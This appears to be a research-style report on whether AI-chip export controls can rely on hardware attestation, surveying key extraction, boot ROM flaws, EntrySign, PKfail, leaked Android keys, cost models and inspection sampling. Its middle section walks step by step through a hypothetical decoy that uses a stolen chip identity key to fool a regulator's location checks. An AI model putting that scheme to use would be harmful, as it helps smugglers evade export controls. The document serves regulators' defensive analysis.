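The researchers didn't need an Nvidia key for this. A draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, addresses the missing link by defining an attestation result for Intel virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is meant for users who need to know that the CPU, virtual machine and GPU are cryptographically bound together. This should catch a borrowed GPU report while the CPU's keys are secret. But if the link depends on the CPU's signature, someone who has stolen the CPU's key can sign a link to any GPU.

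The root cause is hard to remove from existing machines. Intel's older consumer version of SGX used encryption that changed with every write, which would have defeated this attack, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory. Server versions gave up that property to protect up to 1 TB. *TEE.fail* reports that some services have instead begun to check that a CPU is in a secure data centre, or to accept only CPUs on an approved list. These checks make sense for the services' users because an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out. They help a chip regulator much less, because the person with access to the data centre may be the one cheating.

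### Has anyone extracted a data-centre GPU's identity key?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported extracting a data-centre GPU's identity key. Like the other interposer attacks, TEE.fail probably wouldn't work on the H100's own memory. The lack of public cases is only modestly reassuring, because few people had a strong reason to try until recently, and an owner evading export controls wouldn't publish the result.

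Fault injection works on at least one chip of this class. In November 2026, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) described an attack on the CMP 170HX, a restricted mining card related to the A100. Kate used a voltage fault to set fuses that the owner isn't supposed to control, which turned the card into what is effectively an A100 with 80 GB of memory. The modified card is about 1.2 times as fast as the A100 that Nvidia sells, because Nvidia disables some working processor units on every A100 and Kate's cards have them all enabled.

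This attack gave Kate more hardware but no key, and setting a fuse is different from reading a secret stored in one. The A100 is also a generation older than the H100, which starts from a different security processor, so the same fault may not work on the H100. But the attack weakens the argument that AMD's problems aren't evidence about GPUs, because an individual with a mining card could disturb an Nvidia GPU's voltage precisely enough to change its permanent settings.

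### A decoy in Johor

Suppose a company has registered an AI chip, chip X, at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, about 30 km from a regulator's landmark in Singapore. The regulator requires an answer within 5 milliseconds, which shows that whatever answered is within 500 km of the landmark. The company wants to use the chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away.

If the key stays inside the chip, the plan fails, because forwarding the nonce to Shanghai and returning the signature would take at least 38 milliseconds.

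Now suppose that the company has extracted the chip's device identity key before moving it:

1. The company puts the key on a small computer in Johor and ships the chip to Shanghai, where it never contacts the regulator.
2. The landmark in Singapore sends a nonce, and the small computer signs it. The signal spends about 0.3 milliseconds travelling. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the answer arrives after 2.3.
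3. The landmark calculates a maximum distance of 230 km. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, and the nonce is fresh, so chip X passes.
4. The regulator also asks which firmware the chip is running. The small computer creates an attestation key, certifies it with the stolen identity key, and signs a report listing the published reference values.
5. Three months later the regulator requires new firmware. The small computer creates another attestation key and reports the new values. The chip in Shanghai can keep running whatever the company likes.

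More landmarks or stricter timing wouldn't help, because they would only locate the small computer more precisely.

If the company had stolen only the attestation key, the decoy should stop working at step 5, assuming that the update fixed the bug that leaked the key and that the regulator refused keys for the old firmware. The new firmware's key would then exist only inside the chip in Shanghai. Regular compulsory updates would therefore limit the use of a stolen attestation key, but they would not limit the use of a stolen identity key.

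The company also needs to extract the key without destroying the chip. Opening the package to probe the circuits might reveal the key, but it would probably ruin the GPU the company wants to send to Shanghai. A voltage fault is more useful because the chip can survive it, as the AMD processors and Kate's cards did.

The decoy's main weakness is that it isn't a GPU. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports measurements that check a cloud GPU's identity, class and rough location without a key from the manufacturer. In one test, timings placed a server with an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. If a regulator combined a location check with a test that only the right kind of GPU could pass quickly, the company would have to leave a real GPU in Johor. That would make the scheme less profitable, though an older or partly faulty GPU might pass. A regulator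 might also notice the same key being used in two places, but only if the chip in Shanghai used it somewhere the regulator could see.

### Why a stolen key doesn't unlock every licence check

The same theft may not help an attacker bypass a use limit. Suppose chip X accepts only licences that the regulator has signed for a fresh nonce, and checks them with a public key in its fuses. With the stolen identity key, an attacker can sign statements as chip X, but forging a licence would require the regulator's private authority key, which isn't on the chip.

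The company could try to replace the regulator's public key with one of its own, especially if an attack like Kate's lets it set fuses. But a fuse can change only once. Suppose the chip stores a 384-bit hash of the public key, and that a blown fuse represents a 1. About 192 of the bits are already 1 and can't go back to 0. The company would need a key of its own whose hash also had a 1 in each of those 192 positions. The chance that a random key would work is 1 in 2^192, so it would never find one. (A fault that made the chip misread its fuses, or skip the comparison, would be another way in. That would be a bypass of the check, and the company wouldn't need a stolen key for it.)

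However, the company may be able to get a genuine licence by deceiving the regulator. If the regulator issues licences only to chips that pass a location check, the decoy in Johor can pass it in chip X's name. The company sends the nonce from Shanghai to the decoy, which requests a licence for that nonce. The regulator signs the licence, and the company sends it back to Shanghai, where the chip accepts it. A few seconds' delay doesn't matter, because only the location check is timed. But once the regulator suspects chip X, it can refuse the next licence, and the chip will stop when the current one runs out.

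It wouldn't have that power if the licence check used a shared secret. In that design, the chip and the regulator both hold a secret K, and a licence is the result of combining K with the nonce:

licence = HMAC(K, nonce)

With a shared secret K, which Petrie suggested for some of the security blocks, the regulator calculates a licence from K and the chip's nonce, and the chip repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the company extracts K, it can calculate a valid licence for every nonce itself and run the chip indefinitely without contacting the regulator. Petrie's scheme with 10,000 shared secret bits has the same weakness, because anyone who has read all the bits can supply whichever 50 the chip requests.

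If each chip has its own K, a company that extracts one can unlock only that chip, but if the manufacturer saves money by putting the same K in every chip, the company can write licences for all of them. In either case, the regulator needs access to every chip's secret to issue licences, so a thief who copied its database could unlock the whole fleet without opening a server. A regulator using public-key signatures has to protect only the authority key, which it can keep in a few well-guarded places.

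## Which bugs break one chip, and which break every chip of a model?

An owner who unlocks one AI chip gains very little, because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. A regulator therefore needs to know how the work an attack requires grows with the number of chips. A *per-device attack* requires physical work on every chip, such as soldering a wire to its circuit board and disturbing its voltage. A *class break* is a flaw or leaked secret that, once found, lets an attacker defeat every chip of the same product model with little extra work per chip.

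### What would it cost to break 10,000 chips?

A simple model separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of using it:

total cost = finding cost + number of chips × cost per chip

The cost of finding an attack covers research, equipment and any chips ruined during practice. An attacker pays it once, or not at all if somebody else publishes the method. A $5 million research project adds $500 per chip for an owner with 10,000 chips, but $50,000 per chip for an owner with 100. Large owners can therefore justify spending far more on research than small ones.

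An attack that takes hours per chip can still be practical across a large fleet. The voltage attack on AMD's consumer processors took a practised attacker up to three hours per device. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of work for one person, but 15 technicians could finish in a year and 60 in three months. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would cost $3 million. If each chip is worth $30,000, that is 1% of the fleet's $300 million value.

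Breakage can add much more. Suppose each attempt costs c, and either unlocks the chip or ruins it. The chip is worth V, and the probability of ruining it is d. An average attempt then costs c + dV, and the attacker needs 1 ÷ (1 − d) attempts for each success:

cost per success = (c + dV) ÷ (1 − d)

This is the extra cost, on top of the price of the chip that survives. With the illustrative values c = $300 and V = $30,000, it comes to:

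| Chance of ruining the chip | Extra cost per unlocked chip | Share of the chip's price | Extra cost for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300 | 1% | $3 million |
| 1% | $600 | 2% | $6 million |
| 5% | $1,900 | 6% | $19 million |
| 20% | $7,900 | 26% | $79 million |
| 50% | $30,600 | 102% | $306 million |
| 90% | $273,000 | 910% | $2.7 billion |

Even a 1% risk of breakage costs as much as the three hours of labour. If no chips broke, the work would have to take about 300 hours per chip to cost as much as it does with a 50% risk of breakage. A designer who wants physical work to deter attackers should therefore care more about making failed attacks destructive than about making attacks slow. FlexHEG's optional tamper response, which blows fuses throughout the AI chip, would make failed attacks destructive.

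The deterrence needed depends on what an unlocked chip is worth. Suppose a chip with a legal price of $30,000 would sell for twice that in a country that can't import it. The attack is then profitable as long as it adds less than $30,000 to the cost of each working chip, which allows a breakage rate of up to just under 50%. At a 5% breakage rate, the physical work adds little to the cost.

Real attacks could cost less than the formula suggests, because most failed voltage faults on AMD's processors did no damage, and attackers should break fewer chips with practice. But those processors were ordinary CPUs, and there seem to be no published breakage rates for data-centre GPUs, so we don't know which row of the table applies to them.

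### Boot ROM flaws: the Tegra X1

Every chip of a model normally has the same boot ROM, so a mistake in that code usually breaks all of them (a class break). The best-known example is in Nvidia's Tegra X1, a combined processor and graphics chip made for small devices, not data centres. Most people who own one have it in a Nintendo Switch games console.

In April 2018 Katherine Temkin, a member of the Switch-hacking project ReSwitched, published a flaw named Fusée Gelée in the chip's recovery mode, which lets a computer load software over USB into a device that won't start. The ROM accepted recovery commands only if they had valid signatures. But the code that handled routine USB requests copied as much data as the connected computer specified. An unsigned, oversized request could therefore overwrite the memory that determined what the processor ran next.

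This happened before the ROM had locked away its secrets. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that it compromised the chip's entire root of trust, including secrets stored in fuses. An attacker needed a USB connection and physical access to the device while it was starting.

Nvidia had provided a way to correct the ROM with small patches stored in fuses. But the factory also burns a fuse that marks a device as ready for sale, which blocks access to the patch fuses. Temkin therefore had no fix for devices already sold, and suggested telling customers so that they could move to other devices where possible. Temkin believed the flaw was in every Switch, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), which also reported that Nvidia declined to comment. Nintendo later began selling revised consoles that were reportedly immune, according to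 Linux Today's *Nintendo Found a Way to Patch an Unpatchable Coldboot Exploit*.

Temkin had agreed with Nvidia to wait until June to publish the full exploit, unless another group disclosed the flaw sooner. One did, and Temkin released it. Another group, Team Xecuter, was already preparing to sell its own version. Within weeks, anyone else could get a working exploit in roughly the time it takes to download a program.

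AMD's security processor has had the same kind of mistake. Slides published by Black Hat (2023) list two cases in which data overflowed the memory set aside for it, letting an attacker run their own code. The 2019 case was in the boot stage after the ROM, and AMD fixed it with a firmware update. The 2020 case was in the ROM, and AMD could fix it only in later generations of the chip.

### From one Tegra X2 to all of them

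Nvidia's next chip, the Tegra X2, didn't have Temkin's flaw. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues tested whether it was vulnerable to voltage faults. They used a development board, but the same chip was in Tesla's Autopilot computers and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems.

The researchers found that the ROM contained a hidden loader, which Nvidia used for testing and which would run unsigned code. Fuses were supposed to disable it in products on sale. A brief voltage drop while the processor checked those fuses made it take the wrong branch and start the loader. The search for the right timing took about eight hours and succeeded twice. After that, the researchers could reliably start the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two.

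So far this was a per-device attack, because an attacker would have to modify each board and repeat the fault every time the device started. A small circuit left inside the device could repeat the fault automatically, as Team Xecuter's implant for the Switch does. Nvidia reproduced the results and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For the X2, it suggested that device makers protect the circuit board with tough epoxy and metal shielding. This would make each chip harder to attack, though Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker might move the chip to a custom board.

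But the fault also let the researchers copy the full boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next boot stage. Nvidia supplies that stage already encrypted, so the decryption key presumably works on every X2. They found signs that the ROM holds up to 63 more keys, one for each device maker. Device makers would use these keys to protect secrets sent to a factory they don't trust.

In 2024 Elise Amber Katze started investigating the Tegra X2 because Magic Leap was shutting down the activation servers for one of its headsets, which would make working devices nearly useless. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes how Katze used fault injection to copy the boot ROM from a single development kit. In that code, Katze found a flaw in the USB recovery mode of every Tegra X2. It gave an attacker the highest level of control, and it worked on Tesla's Autopilot hardware too. Katze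 presented the findings on 29 December 2025, according to the schedule of the Chaos Computer Club (2025). Red Hot Cyber notes that no software update can correct the flaw.

Katze used a voltage fault on one board to find the flaw, but exploiting it on other devices takes only a USB connection. In the cost model, the difficult physical work is part of the finding cost. Similarly, Bittner and colleagues report that attackers first used voltage faults to get the Tegra X1's boot ROM code, then found a bug by reading it.

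Security notices often describe an attack as needing "physical access", which could mean three hours of soldering or a few minutes with a cable. If the USB attack took five minutes per device, attacking 10,000 devices would take about 830 hours, or five months of work for one person, with little risk of breakage. Attacking data-centre GPUs might be even faster, because the host computer already exchanges messages with the GPU's security processor. An owner might be able to exploit a similar ROM flaw on a whole fleet by running a script.

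The need for physical access is also a poor guide to whether a flaw is permanent. In 2025 Nvidia disclosed another recovery-mode flaw, this time in its Jetson and IGX Orin products for robots and industrial machines. The attacker again needed physical access, but security updates were available, according to heise online's *AI platforms*.

Hiding the ROM code doesn't protect it for long. Bittner and colleagues used leaked source code for the X1 and its successor, which they say "massively increased" their understanding of the X2. The successor's code contained many of the standard defences against voltage faults, but Nvidia hadn't used them in the X2. Caliptra's developers publish their ROM code, which makes flaws easier for attackers to find but also gives outsiders a chance to find them before a manufacturer puts the code into silicon.

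### A flawed signature check: EntrySign

EntrySign is a class break that needs no physical access. It affects AMD's server and consumer CPUs from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and involves their *microcode*, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions. AMD can fix CPU faults by issuing microcode patches, and the CPUs are supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed. Google researchers found a way to write their own patches and make the CPUs accept them.

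As in Caliptra, the public key arrives with the signed code, and the chip checks the key against a stored hash. This is safe only if nobody can produce a different key with the same hash. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes Google's explanation of what went wrong. AMD had used a function called CMAC, which isn't designed to be a hash function. It is meant for people who share a secret key and want to confirm that nobody else has altered a message. Apart from some special treatment of the last block, it works through the data like this:

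result(n) = Encrypt(K, result(n−1) XOR block(n))

K is the secret key, and XOR combines two strings bit by bit. Without K, nobody can predict how changing the data will affect the final result. But anyone who has K can follow every intermediate step and work out what to add to altered data to keep the final result the same. A proper hash function has no secret key and remains secure even though everyone can see how it works.

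Every Zen CPU needs K to check AMD's patches, so anyone who extracts it from one CPU can forge patches for all the CPUs that use it. Google's researchers mention that an attacker might read K from the silicon with an electron microscope, or infer it from power consumption. As with the Tegra X2, expensive work on one chip would have broken all the others. But the researchers found an easier way when they noticed that the K in an old Zen 1 CPU was an example key printed in a US government standard for CMAC, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4.

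They used K to generate new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and a microcode patch with the same signature as something AMD had signed. Loading such a patch requires administrator rights, which a server's owner already has, so the attack costs almost nothing per machine and doesn't damage anything.

AMD rated the bug's severity 7.2 ("high") because malicious microcode could defeat the protection of confidential virtual machines. Such microcode could also, for example, make the CPU's random-number instruction always return 4 (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*). On an AI chip with a similar flaw, a fixed random number would let the owner reuse an old licence.

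Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. The motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on its website in January 2025, apparently by mistake. Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February. Google published the details and its tools on 5 March, and AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April.

AMD could repair this flaw even though its description places the faulty check in the CPU's ROM. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the AMD Secure Processor so that the new check is in place before the CPU's main cores can load a patch. A flaw in ROM therefore isn't always permanent, because other trusted code may run early enough to correct it.

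The fix still has to be installed on each machine. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a full fix requires new startup firmware from the machine's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. An owner who wants to keep the flaw can choose not to install the firmware. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes researchers using unpatched systems to write and test custom microcode after AMD had released its fixes.

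### A leaked authority key: PKfail

Even without a flaw in the chip or its code, careless handling of a key can cause a class break, as with PKfail, which affected PCs and servers.

The startup firmware in these machines contains a *Platform Key*, the top key in the secure boot hierarchy. Each device maker is supposed to create its own and guard the private half in special hardware. But many device makers build on firmware from a few suppliers, such as American Megatrends (AMI), which provides test keys for development. AMI's test keys had certificates labelled "DO NOT TRUST". According to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), no software enforced that warning, and many products shipped with the test keys still in them.

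This was already bad practice, because several companies were relying on keys that none of them controlled. Then the private half of one key leaked. Matrosov and Pagani, of the security company Binarly, traced the leak to a collection of firmware code that someone published on GitHub in January 2023 and that stayed there until June. Anyone who copied the key could get malicious startup software past secure boot on every machine that trusted it. Binarly's *PKFail* dates the public disclosure to July 2024 and says the leak affected hundreds of products and millions of devices.

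Binarly later examined 80,000 firmware images from more than a decade and found 22 different test keys of this kind across 10% of them. One key was in 483 products from six companies, including Dell, Lenovo and the server maker Supermicro. Users of Binarly's free scanner also found such keys in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines, according to TechSpot. The damage from a shared authority key can therefore reach well beyond one model, or even one manufacturer.

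AMI said its test keys were for development, not production. Supermicro said its latest firmware no longer had the problem, and Intel said it no longer supported the affected products. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor of AMI, said every independent firmware supplier had at some time had a customer forget to replace its test keys. The publicity seems to have helped, because by October 2025 Binarly had found almost no new firmware with the problem that year.

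A firmware update can replace a Platform Key, but it can't replace the key that verifies startup firmware on machines that use Intel's Boot Guard, because that key's hash is fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani list several leaks of Boot Guard keys. A ransomware group stole some from the computer maker MSI in 2023, and others turned up in 2025 inside a firmware update package from the manufacturer Clevo. Devices that trust the leaked keys remain vulnerable years later.

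An AI chip that stores a regulator's public key in fuses would be in the same position as the Boot Guard machines, unless its designer included spare keys. An attacker would get the matching private key by breaking into an office network or noticing it in a public download, and the difficulty of doing so wouldn't depend on how well the chip resists voltage faults.

### Which attackers could use which bugs?

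*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* groups potential attackers into three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly attack software, for example by modifying poorly protected firmware, disguising their workloads or exploiting mistakes in a licence check.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** could also use voltage faults, or extract keys by measuring a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.
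- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused beam of ions. They could also plant a backdoor while a chip is being designed or made.

The paper argues that even a state couldn't afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, so its most dangerous option is a backdoor that reaches every chip in a production run. It concludes that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs attackers in the first two tiers more than complying and tampering by states leaves evidence that an inspector could find later.

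This standard is sensible for per-device attacks, but it understates what a state could gain from opening a few chips. If opening one revealed a boot ROM flaw or a shared key, the state wouldn't need to open thousands. Katze found a class break this way without a state's resources.

The tiers are also a better guide to who can develop an attack than to who can use one. Google's specialists found EntrySign, but since March 2025 anyone has been able to download their tools. Even a company with no security researchers could use a published class break. The following table separates the two abilities. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above, except for the last two rows, which rely on the paper's reasoning about states.

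| Type of bug | Who could find or create it | Who could then use it | Cost for each extra chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM flaw reachable through a port (Tegra X1 and X2) | A skilled individual | Anyone with the exploit and a cable | Minutes of work |
| Signature-check flaw reachable from software (EntrySign) | A specialist team | Anyone with administrator rights | Almost nothing |
| Leaked authority key (PKfail) | A thief, or anyone who notices the leak | Anyone with a copy | Almost nothing |
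| Weakness to voltage faults | Academics or a skilled individual | An owner who can hire technicians | Hours of work, plus breakage |
| Secrets or circuits exposed by opening the chip | A state laboratory | A state laboratory, unless the secret is shared by many chips | Very high, with many ruined chips |
| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | A state | Whoever knows how to trigger it | Almost nothing |

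A commercial owner with a large enough fleet might also find a voltage attack worthwhile. In the example above, unlocking 10,000 chips at 5% breakage cost about $19 million, which is small compared with the $300 million the company spent on the chips. An attack's tier therefore depends on the size of the fleet as well as the attacker's skill.

The main adversary Petrie considers is even richer. It is a secret project with $1 billion that wants 10,000 unlocked chips, so it can spend $100,000 on each. Each working chip costs (V + c) ÷ (1 − d), including the purchase price, so with the same illustrative values the project could afford to ruin about 70% of the chips it attacked. It would then have to buy about 33,000 chips, and hiding that purchase might be harder than paying for it.

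*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes secrecy into account by distinguishing minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert attacker has to hire technicians and replace ruined chips without attracting attention, while a government that has openly abandoned an agreement doesn't. The need for physical work therefore deters covert attackers more. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle to using a class break, because a few people could use one on a whole fleet without opening a server.

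CNAS also recommends bug bounties and a public prize for finding hardware security vulnerabilities in today's AI chips. These make particular sense for class breaks, because once an attacker has found one, the cost of attacking each chip no longer offers much protection. A prize would be most useful before manufacture, while the maker can still change the boot ROM.

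## Which failures could a regulator detect?

An owner who unlocks thousands of chips also has to keep the regulator from noticing. Some attacks show up in the chips' attestation reports, but others leave a trace only on the hardware or in somebody's records, and a few leave no trace.

No regulator yet runs a system like this for AI chips, so the traces in the table are inferences from how each failure works.

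| Failure | Trace | How a regulator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps flawed older firmware | Outdated version in the report | Compare reports with a current list |
| Firmware changes after the check, or the genuine key signs a false measurement | None in the report | Examine the machine; compare its electricity use with its declared work |
| The report comes from another machine | Extra delay if the machines are far apart, none within a building | Ask for each registered chip by its identity |
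| The verifier accepts a bad report | The report itself | Run corrected checks on stored reports |
| The chip runs without a licence | Silence, because it stops requesting licences | Ask to see any chip that stops renewing |
| Someone misuses a genuine debug token | An entry in the signing service's log; on Caliptra, changed keys | Compare tokens with repair records |
| Stolen attestation key | Outdated version, once an update fixes the leak | Require updates and reject old versions |
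| Stolen device identity key | One identity in two places, if the owner uses both copies; otherwise none | Ask for the chip itself |
| Stolen authority key that certifies devices | Certificates for chips that nobody made | Compare certificates with production records |
| Stolen authority key that signs licences | Licences that the regulator never issued | Read the licences on a sample of chips, if the chips store them |
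| Voltage faults and other physical attacks | Solder or probe marks and an unusual number of dead chips; sometimes none | Inspect chips; compare failure rates |

Outdated firmware is the easiest failure to detect, unless the bug also lets the owner forge the version number. It is much harder to interpret a chip that doesn't respond, because a smuggler who hasn't stolen the chip's key can leave it disconnected, and chips also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks can't work during shipping and storage, so a regulator can't tell a disconnected chip running in Shanghai from one still in a box in Penang. A regulator could limit how long a chip may go without responding before its owner has to produce it. But that requires knowing which chips exist and who has them. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's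 intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times.

A regulator can prove that at least two devices hold the same chip's key if the key is used in two distant places at nearly the same time. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt each send chip X a fresh nonce within the same minute, and each receives a valid signature after 2 milliseconds. Each signature must have come from within 200 km of the landmark that received it. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so one device could not have produced both.

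Physical attacks can also show up as dead chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. That is only about five replacements a year, so the rate is a rough baseline. At that rate, an owner with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. If the owner attacked the whole fleet and ruined 5% of the chips it tried, it would lose about 530 in getting 10,000 unlocked ones, nearly 12 times the normal annual number. The owner could claim that the dead chips were in storage, but hundreds of chips would still not be reporting.

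### Why a perfect forgery needs other evidence

A verifier can check only the message it receives and when it arrives. If a forged report has the right contents, a valid signature and plausible timing, even better verification software can't reject it without also rejecting genuine reports.

A decoy with a stolen identity key can forge validly signed reports, and so can malicious firmware that can still use the genuine attestation key. To catch them, a regulator needs evidence that the owner can't produce by signing a report, such as the chip itself, the building's electricity bill, or another company's records. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner), an interview with a CSET researcher, lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and overseas inspections among the sources that BIS already uses.

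Attestation might also expose the diverted chip. Suppose a customer rents it in Shanghai and uses Nvidia's attestation to check that it is genuine. The customer's verifier would normally check with Nvidia whether the chip's certificates have been revoked. Nvidia could then notice that the query came from Shanghai while a decoy was responding for the chip in Malaysia. A careful smuggler would avoid this by using the chip privately or not letting customers attest it.

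### Leaked Android keys

Google has years of experience detecting stolen attestation keys. Android phones use attestation to show apps, such as banking apps, that nobody has tampered with the phone's software. According to the Android Developers Blog (2019), manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a "batch attestation key" from Google in each device at the factory.

Android requires manufacturers to share each key among many phones, so that apps can't use it to track an individual phone. One way to comply, according to the Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, is to use the same key for 100,000 phones of a model. This makes a leaked key valuable, since anyone with a copy can make a modified phone appear untouched.

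Keys have leaked repeatedly. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some manufacturers or their suppliers used unencrypted key files, intended for testing, on phones they sold. People then copied the files, and a market for them developed.

Google publishes a list of revoked keys with the reason for each revocation, and Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells app developers to check it before fully trusting a report. A-SIT Plus says Google watches for signs of leaked keys and often revokes them quickly once people start reusing them at scale. A-SIT Plus also cites community reports, which it warns are anecdotal, that revocation commonly takes "days to a couple of weeks" for keys that sellers trade openly.

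*Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026), by the security company Guardsquare, describes signs of key reuse that the recipient of an attestation can see, including a sudden increase in a key's use or one manufacturer's key appearing on another's phones. Regulators could look for similar signs in AI chips, such as an H100's identity key signing a report that lists Blackwell firmware.

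Leaked keys keep working longer when they stay out of public view. Guardsquare found people keeping a leaked key on one remote device and forwarding other phones' requests to it, so nobody else could copy the key or report it to Google. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that Licel spots abused keys two months earlier on average, while apps that rely on the standard checks still accept them. Licel sells this service and so has a commercial interest in the figure, but a gap of that kind is plausible.

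Revoking a shared key also hurts people who did nothing wrong, because every phone that uses the key starts failing the check. One leak could affect 100,000 phones. The Android Developers Blog (2022) acknowledged that revocation could have a "large impact" on the owners of affected phones. Google has been replacing these keys with short-lived certificates that phones obtain over the internet, and it can stop issuing them to phones whose software it knows is compromised.

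Misuse would be easier to detect and stop if each AI chip had its own identity key, because revoking that key would affect only one chip, and even a single use by another device would be suspicious. But Android's detection works because people want to use a stolen key on many phones and with many apps. A chip smuggler might use one on a single decoy that answers one regulator from one place, leaving no unusual pattern to find. Android's experience therefore suggests that a regulator is more likely to catch people who sell forged chip identities than an owner who keeps a stolen key private.

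### How many chips should an inspector check?

If attestation can't reveal altered chips, a regulator can examine a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips is altered, and an inspector picks k chips at random. Each pick misses the altered chips with probability 1 − f, so all k picks miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

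If 1% of chips are altered, a regulator who checks 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If 0.1% are altered, the regulator needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. When the altered fraction is small, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by that fraction.

The size of the fleet hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it. The same 300 checks work for 100,000 chips or a million. But in a fleet of 10,000 with 10 altered chips, about 2,600 checks would be enough instead of 3,000, because the inspector never checks the same chip twice. The inspector must choose the chips from a register, because an owner who chose them would choose unaltered ones.

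A tip about which company to inspect can greatly reduce the number of checks a regulator needs. Suppose a regulator oversees a million chips, and one company has altered 1,000 of its 10,000. Across all million chips, 0.1% are altered, so the regulator needs about 3,000 checks. Within that company, 10% are altered, so 29 checks are enough.

All of this assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they see one. If they recognise it with probability r, the formula becomes:

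chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f × r)^k

| Share of chips altered | Checks needed if r = 100% | If r = 50% | If r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If inspectors can't recognise a compromised chip (r = 0), no number of checks will help. That could easily happen with a software-only attack, especially if the owner can restart the chip with its normal firmware before the inspector arrives. Physical attacks should be easier to recognise, but the marks they leave could be faint. The attack that extracted secrets from AMD's consumer processors used spring-loaded probes and required no soldering. A regulator could estimate r by hiding some altered chips among normal ones and seeing what fraction its inspectors find.

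### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case involved a much cruder deception. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had at least $510 million worth of them diverted to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

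When the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas, including some at a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. They later reused some of these for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. To prepare for that inspection, according to prosecutors, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three defendants, and a second broker, who is not a defendant, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

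Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

A larger sample wouldn't have helped an inspector who only read the stickers. If nearly every server in the warehouse was a replica, f was close to 100%, but r was close to zero. Switching on a single server would have exposed the scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that equipment works, examine the labels for tampering, and check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted in advance.

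They also discuss inspections by live video, which cost less but give the owner more chances to cheat, for example with a deepfake of a compliant data centre. One of their safeguards is a camera with a cryptographic identity certificate in its hardware. The owner would have physical access to that camera, so the regulator would be relying on a second root of trust to make up for the weaknesses of the first. Asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack, doesn't rely on a second root of trust, but it works only if deepfake software can't keep up.

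### Asking for the chip back

Instead of sending an inspector, a regulator could make the owner send in the chip. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would keep a register of chips and pick serial numbers at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would examine it and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

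They argue that this would add little to the work of replacing failed GPUs, which data centres already do at about 0.45% a year. That's right for a small sample from a very large fleet, since requesting 300 chips out of a million affects only 0.03% of them. But requesting 300 from an owner with 10,000 affects 3%, nearly seven times the share normally replaced in a year. A regulator would probably want to start by requesting a few dozen chips from each owner, which is enough to detect diversion of around 10% of an owner's chips.

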